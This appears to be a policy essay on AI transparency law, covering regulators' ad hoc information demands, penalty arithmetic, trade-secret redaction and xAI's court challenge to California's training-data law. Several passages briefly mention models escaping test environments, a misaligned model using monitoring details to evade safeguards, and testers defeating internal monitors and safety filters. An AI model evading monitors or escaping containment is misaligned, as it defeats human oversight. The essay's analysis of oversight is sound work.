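The proposal rested on an executive order of October 2023 and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support national defence. The bureau had already made at least one ad hoc demand under the order in January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models.

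The quarterly system never started. Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) closed on 11 October 2024, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule. The executive order is no longer in force, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* mentions. A reporting power that depends on an executive order can end when the president changes, which is a good reason to put such a power in a statute.

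### Thirty-one questions for Twitter

Australia has tested a similar power in court, though against a social media company. The Online Safety Act 2021 lets the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, issue two kinds of reporting notice. A periodic notice requires reports at regular intervals, and a non-periodic notice requires a single report. Both require the company to explain how far it has met the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a set of standards issued by a minister.

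On 22 February 2023 the commissioner sent Twitter 31 questions about child sexual exploitation material and gave it until 29 March to reply. Most questions asked for a yes, a no or a number, followed by an explanation, so a company could hardly answer with general remarks alone. Justice Wheelahan (2026) described what followed in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*. Twitter merged into X Corp on 15 March, and X Corp replied on the last day with several answers missing or incomplete. The commissioner listed the gaps in a letter on 6 April, and X Corp sent a supplementary response on 5 May.

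The letter worked in 29 days. Nobody who reads a thin public report has any comparable way of getting the missing answers.

The penalty took much longer. In 2023 the commissioner fined X Corp 610,500 Australian dollars and threatened it with 780,000 dollars a day if it kept failing to respond, according to Bird & Bird's *Big tech falls short on child protection claims*. X Corp argued that a notice addressed to Twitter did not bind the merged company. The Federal Court rejected this in October 2024. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, then said the argument might have let foreign companies avoid Australian regulation by merging, eSafety reported. A higher court dismissed X Corp's appeal on 31 July 2025, according to eSafety.

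X Corp then admitted the violation. In May 2026 Wheelahan approved an agreed penalty of 650,000 Australian dollars, close to the maximum of 687,500, plus 100,000 towards the commissioner's costs. He wrote that a penalty of this size would act as a deterrent and would not be "simply a cost of doing business". That seems doubtful, because the penalty was only 39,500 dollars more than the original fine and came more than three years after the notice. There were no daily fines, and the two sides agreed that the violation had ended when X Corp filled the gaps in May 2023.

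According to eSafety, the commissioner originally alleged that X Corp had failed to answer some questions "truthfully and accurately". The court's declaration covers only missing and incomplete answers. A regulator can prove that an answer is blank from the response itself, but needs outside evidence to prove that an answer is false.

X Corp also challenged a notice from March 2024 about terrorist and violent extremist material. According to eSafety, a tribunal decided that the commissioner may ask questions but must frame them by reference to the Basic Online Safety Expectations.

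The commissioner publishes findings based on the companies' answers. In October 2023 it announced that a second group of "tech giants" was falling short on child sexual exploitation, sexual extortion and livestreamed abuse. But the answers can stay secret. Wheelahan sealed X Corp's because they described how the company detects abuse material, and offenders could have used them to avoid detection. The public therefore can't check the regulator's conclusions against what X Corp wrote.

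| | EU AI Act, Article 91 | 2024 Commerce proposal | Australian non-periodic notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | European Commission, through the AI Office | Bureau of Industry and Security | eSafety Commissioner |
| Ground | Checking compliance with the act | National defence, once a company notifies the bureau of a large model or cluster | Checking compliance with the Basic Online Safety Expectations |
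| Deadline | Set in each request | 30 days, then 14 or 7 for follow-ups | Set in each notice; five weeks for Twitter |
| Publication | Not required | Confidential | Regulator publishes findings; X Corp's answers sealed |
| Ways to object | No procedure in the article | Extensions for clarifications only | Tribunal and courts have heard challenges |
| Status | In use since August 2026 | Never took effect | In use |

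### What the American states can ask

None of the three state laws appears to give its agency a general power to send a developer questions and require written answers. California's emergency office must work with the summary it receives. Illinois officials will be able to request the redacted audit report, but that document will already exist.

New York comes closest to having the power to demand a report between scheduled ones. Its office might be able to make rules requiring developers to answer written questions, although a developer could argue in court that such a rule exceeded the office's authority.

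State attorneys general can investigate suspected violations, usually with the help of subpoenas, and California apparently got its figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI from such an investigation. But an investigator normally starts with a suspected violation, so a separate power to demand reports could still be useful when there isn't one. The emergency office itself reads SB 53 as not requiring OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack.

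A subpoena also mostly produces testimony and existing records. An official can use an ad hoc demand to require the company to count or compare something for the first time, before anyone has been accused of wrongdoing. The public may not learn what an investigator found unless the state sues, and in OpenAI's case the state did not sue until four months after the attack.

### What silence costs

Suppose the law requires a developer to disclose a fact, and keeping it secret is worth $5 million to the developer. If the developer withholds the fact, it will pay p × F on average, where p is the chance of discovery and F is the penalty. A developer that cares only about money will withhold the fact whenever p × F is less than $5 million.

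A single penalty of 1 million dollars, the most that SB 53 allows per violation, can't deter this company. Even if it is certain to be caught, it comes out 4 million dollars ahead by withholding the fact. The 3 million dollar penalty that New York and Illinois allow for later violations would still leave it 2 million ahead.

Now suppose the penalty is 1 million dollars a day and the violation lasts 30 days. F is then 30 million, and p × F exceeds 5 million when p is greater than one in six. If discovery is less likely than that, the violation has to last longer before the penalty deters it:

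| Chance of discovery | Days at which the expected penalty equals the gain |
|---|---|
| Certain | 5 |
| 1 in 2 | 10 |
| 1 in 6 | 30 |
| 1 in 10 | 50 |
| 1 in 20 | 100 |

An ad hoc demand helps because officials who ask a precise question know at once if the deadline passes without an answer. More than five days of penalties then outweighs the developer's gain from not answering. A false answer, however, may still have a low chance of being discovered.

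Daily penalties have precedents. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of a violation separately, and a platform that ignores a formal decision under the Digital Services Act can face periodic payments, according to the European Commission's *Commission sends requests for information on generative AI risks* (2024). A large enough single fine can also deter companies from withholding information. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum fine under the AI Act is 300 million euros, so a chance of discovery just above one in 60 would deter it from withholding a fact when doing so is worth 5 million euros.

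The calculation leaves out reputation, which may matter more to a developer than any of these fines. A company caught hiding a danger could lose customers or staff, and anyone the danger harmed could sue. Some companies will also obey the law without calculating the odds.

The example leaves out other things that make deterrence harder. The 5 million dollar figure is invented, and a company about to raise billions from investors might value a few weeks of silence at far more. Courts can impose less than the maximum penalty, and a penalty paid after three years of litigation costs less in today's money. The example also assumes that withholding the fact breaks the law. If a company can lawfully leave it out of a summary, the penalty is zero however likely discovery is. An ad hoc demand would remove that defence by requiring the company to disclose the fact.

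### Fishing, politics, leaks and staff

Companies can fairly object that officials might ask for everything in the hope of finding something. The Commerce Department's proposal was open to this objection because it let the bureau add questions on almost any safety matter. The Australian tribunal addressed the problem by tying each question to a published standard, and Article 91 similarly requires the Commission to state the purpose of its request. A law could also limit the number of demands a year, with an exception after an incident. But if the permitted grounds are too narrow, officials cannot ask about a new danger that no existing duty covers, and their demands will have the same gaps as the template.

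Political misuse is harder to prevent. A government could send excessive questions to a company it dislikes, or time a demand to embarrass it. Requiring written reasons and giving companies quick access to a court would help. So would a rule that officials ask every comparable developer the same question unless the reason for asking concerns only one of them. Outsiders can check whether officials follow that rule only if the authority publishes the question and the names of the recipients, even if it keeps the answers confidential. Australia's regulator publicly named Twitter, TikTok and Google when it questioned them in 2023. The European Commission has not said who received its August requests, so it is difficult to tell whether it treated developers alike.

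Leaks are a danger because a full answer about a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" but planned to have companies email their quarterly notifications, though it also invited advice on how to collect and store the data. Officials can reduce the risk by asking only for what they need and by reading the most dangerous material on the company's premises, as auditors in Illinois may have to. The sealing of X Corp's answers shows that a regulator can take a company to court without exposing the information it collected.

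The shortage of expert staff may be the most serious problem. Before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is a small team to question the largest developers, read their replies and decide what to ask next. Misreading a good answer could do harm, because the company could later truthfully say that it had told the authorities about the danger.

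The EU borrows expertise from its scientific panel, independent evaluators and its cybersecurity agency. A regulator without such help can still ask fewer, narrower questions. Almost anyone can understand a count of escaped models, for example, and if the count turns out to be false, a lawyer can prove the violation without understanding how the models work.

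## How trade secrecy and competition shape what is disclosed

A regulator that gets a full answer still has to decide how much of it the public may see. The company will usually argue for less. It may be concerned that rivals could copy what it discloses, that attackers could use the information to steal a model or defeat its safeguards, or that the facts could embarrass the company or help someone sue it.

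SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details, but not facts that are merely embarrassing. A developer that wants to hide an embarrassing fact therefore has a motive to call it a trade secret. Sometimes that label will be accurate, because a fact can be both embarrassing and a trade secret.

Training data is a good example. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes a hypothetical group of developers that train models on legal material. Most might use only the courts' own websites, while one also uses the legal site Justia or the Government Publishing Office and ends up with a better model. If that developer had to name its sources, its rivals could collect the same material. But copyright owners could also use the list to identify developers to sue.

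| Item | Could rivals copy it? | Could attackers misuse it? | Could it embarrass the company or lead to lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, especially rare sources and cleaning methods | Rarely | Yes, over copyright and privacy |
| Computing power | Partly, since it reveals costs and plans | Rarely | Rarely |
| Test results | Rarely, since a score doesn't show how to build the model | Sometimes, if they point to a useful ability or a weakness | Yes, if the company released the model despite bad results |
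| Safeguards | Partly | Yes, if described in detail | Yes, if they are weak |
| Internal use | Yes, if it shows how the company speeds up its research | Sometimes, if it shows which systems a model can reach | Yes, if people check little of the model's work |

The risk of a disclosure depends on its level of detail as much as its subject. A company reveals little by disclosing that it monitors its models, but an attacker could use a list of the phrases that trigger an alarm. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model might use such details to evade its safeguards.

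They raise another concern that doesn't fit neatly into the table. If a company disclosed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal models, its rivals might feel they had to speed up their own automated research. The company might lose little, but everyone else could be worse off. This is a good reason to give the figure to regulators rather than the public.

Some of these reasons also last longer than others. A training method loses much of its value once rivals discover it or the model becomes outdated. A security flaw is mostly harmless after the company fixes it, but an embarrassing fact can remain embarrassing for years.

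### From the GPT-4 report to current practice

In 2020, OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, and the share of its training data from each source. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included many exam scores but omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, training method and how the company assembled the data.

OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. It did not say which reason applied to which detail. Competition could justify almost any omission, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how many parameters the model had. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

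OpenAI did not mention lawsuits, but authors sued it over its training data later that year, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. According to xAI, the court issued an order in 2024 to protect training data from disclosure. The authors' lawyers could therefore examine material that the public could not.

OpenAI also wrote in the GPT-4 report that it planned to share more technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. That would have been confidential reporting on a small scale, to readers chosen by the company.

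Developers still withhold much the same kinds of information. The 2025 transparency index showed that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose far more about their safeguards than about their computing power. xAI publishes model cards with test results, such as those for political bias, but is fighting in court to keep its training data secret.

Companies have become a little more open about internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, which showed a large jump in its cyber abilities. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff reported being four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used Codex to monitor and debug Codex's own training.

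The last two disclosures are useful, but they are also good advertising. Neither shows how much of the models' work a person checked. That figure would reveal more about the risk and might be less flattering.

### Why some companies disclose and others stay silent

Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news, because a seller with good news would have shared it. In the simplest case, every seller except the worst then discloses voluntarily.

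Suppose five firms have qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five levels but not which firm has which, and they value each firm at the quality they believe it has.

If all five firms stay silent, buyers value each at the average, which is 3. Firm 5 gains by proving it is worth 5. Buyers then know that the silent firms are worth 1 to 4, with an average of 2.5, so firm 4 discloses too. The remaining three average 2, so firm 3 discloses. Firms 1 and 2 then average 1.5, so firm 2 discloses. Buyers now know that the last silent firm is worth 1, so disclosing makes no difference to it. Economists call this unravelling.

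Two years later, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that a cost of disclosure, such as the advantage rivals gain from the information, can stop the unravelling. Buyers can no longer be sure that a silent firm has bad news, because its news may be good but not good enough to justify the cost.

Suppose disclosure costs each firm 1.2. Firm 5 still discloses, since 5 minus 1.2 is 3.8, more than the 3 it would get by staying silent. Firm 4 gets 2.8 by disclosing and 2.5 by staying silent, so it also discloses. Firm 3 would get only 1.8 by disclosing, while buyers value the silent firms at 2. It stays silent along with firms 1 and 2, and the process stops.

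| Cost of disclosure | Firms that disclose | What buyers think a silent firm is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 1 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 3, 4 and 5 | 1.5 |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | 4 and 5 | 2 |
| Between 1.5 and 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More than 2 | None | 3 |

At a cost of 1.2, buyers overvalue firm 1 by one point and can't tell it from firm 3. Under a safety law, firm 1 would be the developer the public most needs to know about.

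The table assumes that everyone starts out silent. If buyers already expected firm 3 to disclose, they would assume that any silent firm was 1 or 2 and value it at 1.5. Firm 3 would then do better by disclosing, which would get it 1.8. So at the same cost of 1.2, either two or three firms might disclose, depending on what buyers expect. This gives supporters of public reports some hope that a habit of disclosure can sustain itself once it starts. But disclosure can also shrink if buyers stop expecting it, even if the cost stays the same.

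AI developers differ from these five firms in several ways. Outsiders often don't know whether a developer has run a particular test, so they can't tell a company that never ran it from one that is withholding a bad result. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this kind of doubt can also keep firms silent. And a good safety report may not raise a developer's value much, since customers have little reason of their own to reward it.

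Silence is also harder to interpret for some facts than for others. A company that won't describe its training data may be protecting an unusually good method or hiding its use of pirated books, and outsiders can't tell which. It has less excuse for leaving out the result of a standard safety test that rivals publish, since a score reveals little about how to build a model. This may be one reason companies publish more about tests than about data.

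### What a mandate changes and redaction gives back

A company that discloses alone helps its rivals and gets nothing in return, but if all of them have to disclose too, it can learn from their reports.

Suppose that 0.8 of the cost of 1.2 comes from rivals using what a firm discloses, and the other 0.4 comes from everything else, including lawsuits and the work of writing the report. If the law makes all five firms disclose and each learns things worth 0.5 from the others, the net cost to each falls to 0.7. The 0.4 doesn't change, because attackers and lawyers can read a compulsory report as easily as a voluntary one.

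When developers disclose their methods, the firm with the most valuable ones gives away more than it learns, and a foreign or smaller rival that the law does not cover can read the reports without publishing its own. The leading developers therefore have a reason to resist detailed questions about how they build their models, even if they support reports on safety.

An unlimited right to redact would undo the effect of the mandate. A firm could read its rivals' reports even if it redacted its own, so learning from them would no longer be a reason to disclose, and the cost of disclosing would return to 1.2. If nobody checked the redactions, firms 1, 2 and 3 would call their results trade secrets, firms 4 and 5 would publish, and readers would value every redacted report at 2.

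Real redaction rules are stricter than this, but by varying amounts:

| | AB 2013 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer may redact | No right to redact | Trade secrets and security details, among others | Trade secrets, "risk-prevention mechanisms", cybersecurity, and anything necessary for public safety, national security or compliance with other laws |
| What it must publish about the redaction | Does not apply | A description of what it removed and a justification | The same |
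| How long it must keep the redacted material | Does not apply | Five years | At least five years |
| Whether government receives the full version | Does not apply | Not automatically | Yes, the Under Secretary does |

*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a legal commentary (Sokhansanj, 2026), calls the right to redact under SB 53 a "safety valve". This right makes the law less likely to destroy a trade secret, and so less vulnerable in court, but it somewhat reduces transparency.

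Under SB 53, the full version stays with the company, which must keep it for five years. This helps if an investigation begins later, because the company can't claim to have thrown the material away. But an official who reads only the public description may never have a reason to ask for the full version.

The federal bill would give officials both the redacted and unredacted versions, so they could check whether a redaction hid a security detail or just a bad test result. The U.S. House text would also let the Under Secretary set standards for justifying redactions, but it does not expressly let the Under Secretary order a developer to restore what it redacted. The Attorney General could sue for a penalty and an injunction, but a lawsuit would be a slow way to get a redacted paragraph restored.

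The bill's phrase "risk-prevention mechanisms" is also very broad. It could cover the exact settings of a filter, which a developer should keep secret, or the fact that a model has no filter. If a developer redacted everything the phrase could cover, readers would see test results but not what the developer did about them.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013, California's training-data law, has no equivalent of SB 53's right to redact. xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day xAI published a short, general disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case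 continued.

xAI claimed as trade secrets the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. It said that it requires confidentiality agreements and limits access to staff who need the data for a particular project. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. xAI argued that secrecy is what makes a trade secret valuable, so forcing a company to publish one takes it completely.

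xAI also argued that the law would be a taking even under a more flexible test that weighs a company's expectations, its losses and the character of the government's action. It began building models in 2023, before lawmakers introduced AB 2013, yet the law covers systems released since January 2022. And xAI argued that consumers care how well a model works, so that its rivals would be the main beneficiaries of the disclosures. It dwelt on what rivals would learn from xAI, but AB 2013 binds those rivals too, so xAI would also learn about their data.

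xAI argued on free speech grounds that California may not force a company to publish statements it would rather not make. AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security, aircraft or national defence, and xAI argued that these exemptions favour some viewpoints over others. It wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. It also called the law too vague to follow, because a company couldn't know whether a "high-level summary" should be "100 words or 100 pages".

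According to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026), California replied that AB 2013 requires companies to disclose only factual and commercial information, not trade secrets, and that the statute gives them enough guidance. The advocacy group S.T.O.P. (2026), which supports the law, points out that developers don't have to hand over the datasets themselves, their algorithms or their source code.

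Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026. He first ruled that xAI could bring the case, because it had disclosed only a little, clearly did not want to disclose more, and California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. xAI won only this point, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

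Bernal accepted that datasets might be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The company had explained why unusual data could be valuable but had not alleged that its own data was unusual, for example that its datasets were notably larger or smaller than its competitors' or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. This is difficult for any company in xAI's position, because it has to describe a secret specifically to protect it. Courts can make this easier by accepting such details under seal.

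On free speech, Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they give people information about a product they might use. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces much of his reasoning.

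Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now. He noted that the law lists what a summary must contain and that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

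xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At the hearing on 18 November 2026 the three judges appeared sceptical of the company's case and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. Bernal's order is therefore the only ruling so far on xAI's claims, and it did not finally decide any of them.

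California may find it hard to win this case and also enforce the law strictly. Sokhansanj points out that if the attorney general accepts disclosures as general as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, xAI will struggle to show that the law takes anything valuable. General and abstract information is also harder to claim as a trade secret, according to another commentary from LawAI, which published his. But Bernal left room for xAI to prove that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, and less detailed summaries will make that easier to prove. Demanding more detail would strengthen California's free speech defence but weaken its trade secret defence.

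The result could also affect safety reports. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for xAI on free speech could threaten SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act. California wants the appeals court to apply rational basis review, a lenient test that would protect most disclosure laws. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to laws other than AB 2013, and SB 53's right to redact would help California defend that law against a trade secret claim.

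That right is less useful against a free speech claim, because a company can object to publishing a report even if it contains no secrets. Safety reports may also be harder to defend as purely factual than lists of datasets, because a developer must judge how much risk remains. xAI's lawyers cited a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report on their content policies.

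A ruling against compelled public statements might leave requirements for confidential reports in place. PPC Land reports that Bernal distinguished laws that make a company address the public directly from those that make it report to the government. Under recent Ninth Circuit precedent, laws that compel companies to address the public generally face strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. States worried about losing in court could require companies to disclose more to officials and less to the public.

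### Publishing more without giving secrets away

A company can often give readers much of what they need without publishing the exact fact. The best way to do this depends on whether publishing the fact would risk copying, misuse or embarrassment.

Ranges work well for quantities. A rival can't reproduce a model just from knowing that it was trained on between 100 and 300 trillion tokens, but readers can still use that range to compare it with other models. But the bands have to be much narrower than the European ones. If each covered roughly a threefold range, starting with 10 to 30 trillion, models trained on 11 trillion and 500 trillion tokens would be three bands apart instead of sharing one. Developers could report computing power in the same way.

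Ranges only work for numbers. A developer might be able to disclose a rare data source by category, such as "commercial legal archives", but the category would be less useful to a copyright owner than the source's name and would still give rivals a hint.

Delaying publication works better for secrets that lose value over time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers first tell auditors and regulators how their internal models relate to their public ones, then publish the information a little later. A delay of two or three months might protect a company's plans for an unreleased model, but a rare dataset could still be worth copying after a year.

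Delayed disclosure works poorly for safety warnings. Customers need to know about a model's dangerous abilities before they use it, and researchers can't test a safeguard if the company describes it only after replacing it. If AI progress continues at the speed discussed earlier, a year's delay would mean that the public's latest risk report covered a much weaker model than those in use.

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer postpone the public release report for a model it deploys under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as it sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time of deployment. The public version becomes due when the developer first deploys the model without those obligations. The delay is sensible for a short trial with a few defence customers, but the bill sets no time limit, so a developer that kept a model under such obligations permanently would never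 have to publish the report.

Aggregated figures protect individual companies by combining their answers. Suppose five developers tell the government how often their models escaped a test environment in the last quarter, and the counts are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 17. If an official publishes only the total of 20 or the average of four, the public learns roughly how common escapes are, but not that one company accounts for 85 per cent of them. Nobody outside government can then press that company to explain.

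With so few companies, aggregation may not keep much secret from rivals either, because each developer can subtract its own figure from the total. The one with 17 escapes would know that the other four had three between them. If only two companies had answered, each would know the other's figure. Aggregation would therefore hide the worst performer from customers, but its rivals could still infer quite a lot.

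For dangerous details, the best option is usually a confidential annex, a section of the report sent only to officials or approved experts. Keeping these details from everyone outside the company also carries risks, because outsiders find problems that staff miss. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Government testers in Britain and the United States received unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters and found ways around them, and the companies used these findings to improve the filters.

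Charnock and colleagues concede that a company with an annex may still worry about what regulators will think of its internal practices, but they argue that the company benefits from finding problems early. Outside experts who read the annex can't reassure the public much if they aren't allowed to discuss it. A useful arrangement would let them publish their conclusions and have the developer list the subjects the annex covers.

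Ranges, delays and annexes depend on the company classifying its facts honestly. An outside checker could review each redaction and ask whether a rival would pay for the information or an attacker could use it. If neither was true, and there was no other legal ground for withholding the fact, it would go back into the public report.

In the five-firm example, suppose firms 1 and 2 have no real secrets, only poor results, and the other three have secrets worth protecting. A competent checker would reject the redactions of firms 1 and 2. Readers would then know that any redacted report came from firm 3, 4 or 5, and would value it at 4, the average of the three. Firm 5 could get only 3.8 by disclosing, so all three would probably redact.

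In this example, the checker would lead the best firms, 4 and 5, to disclose less than before. But the two worst firms could no longer hide among the others, and firm 3 could keep its secret without looking like them. That seems a good trade for a law about catastrophic risk. Careful companies would also have a selfish reason to support checks on redactions, provided they trust the checker not to leak.

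Real reports are harder to sort, because one paragraph may contain both a trade secret and a bad result. The checker would have to separate them, perhaps by publishing the test score and withholding the method. It would also have to compare each summary with the full assessment, to catch awkward facts that the company left out instead of redacting.
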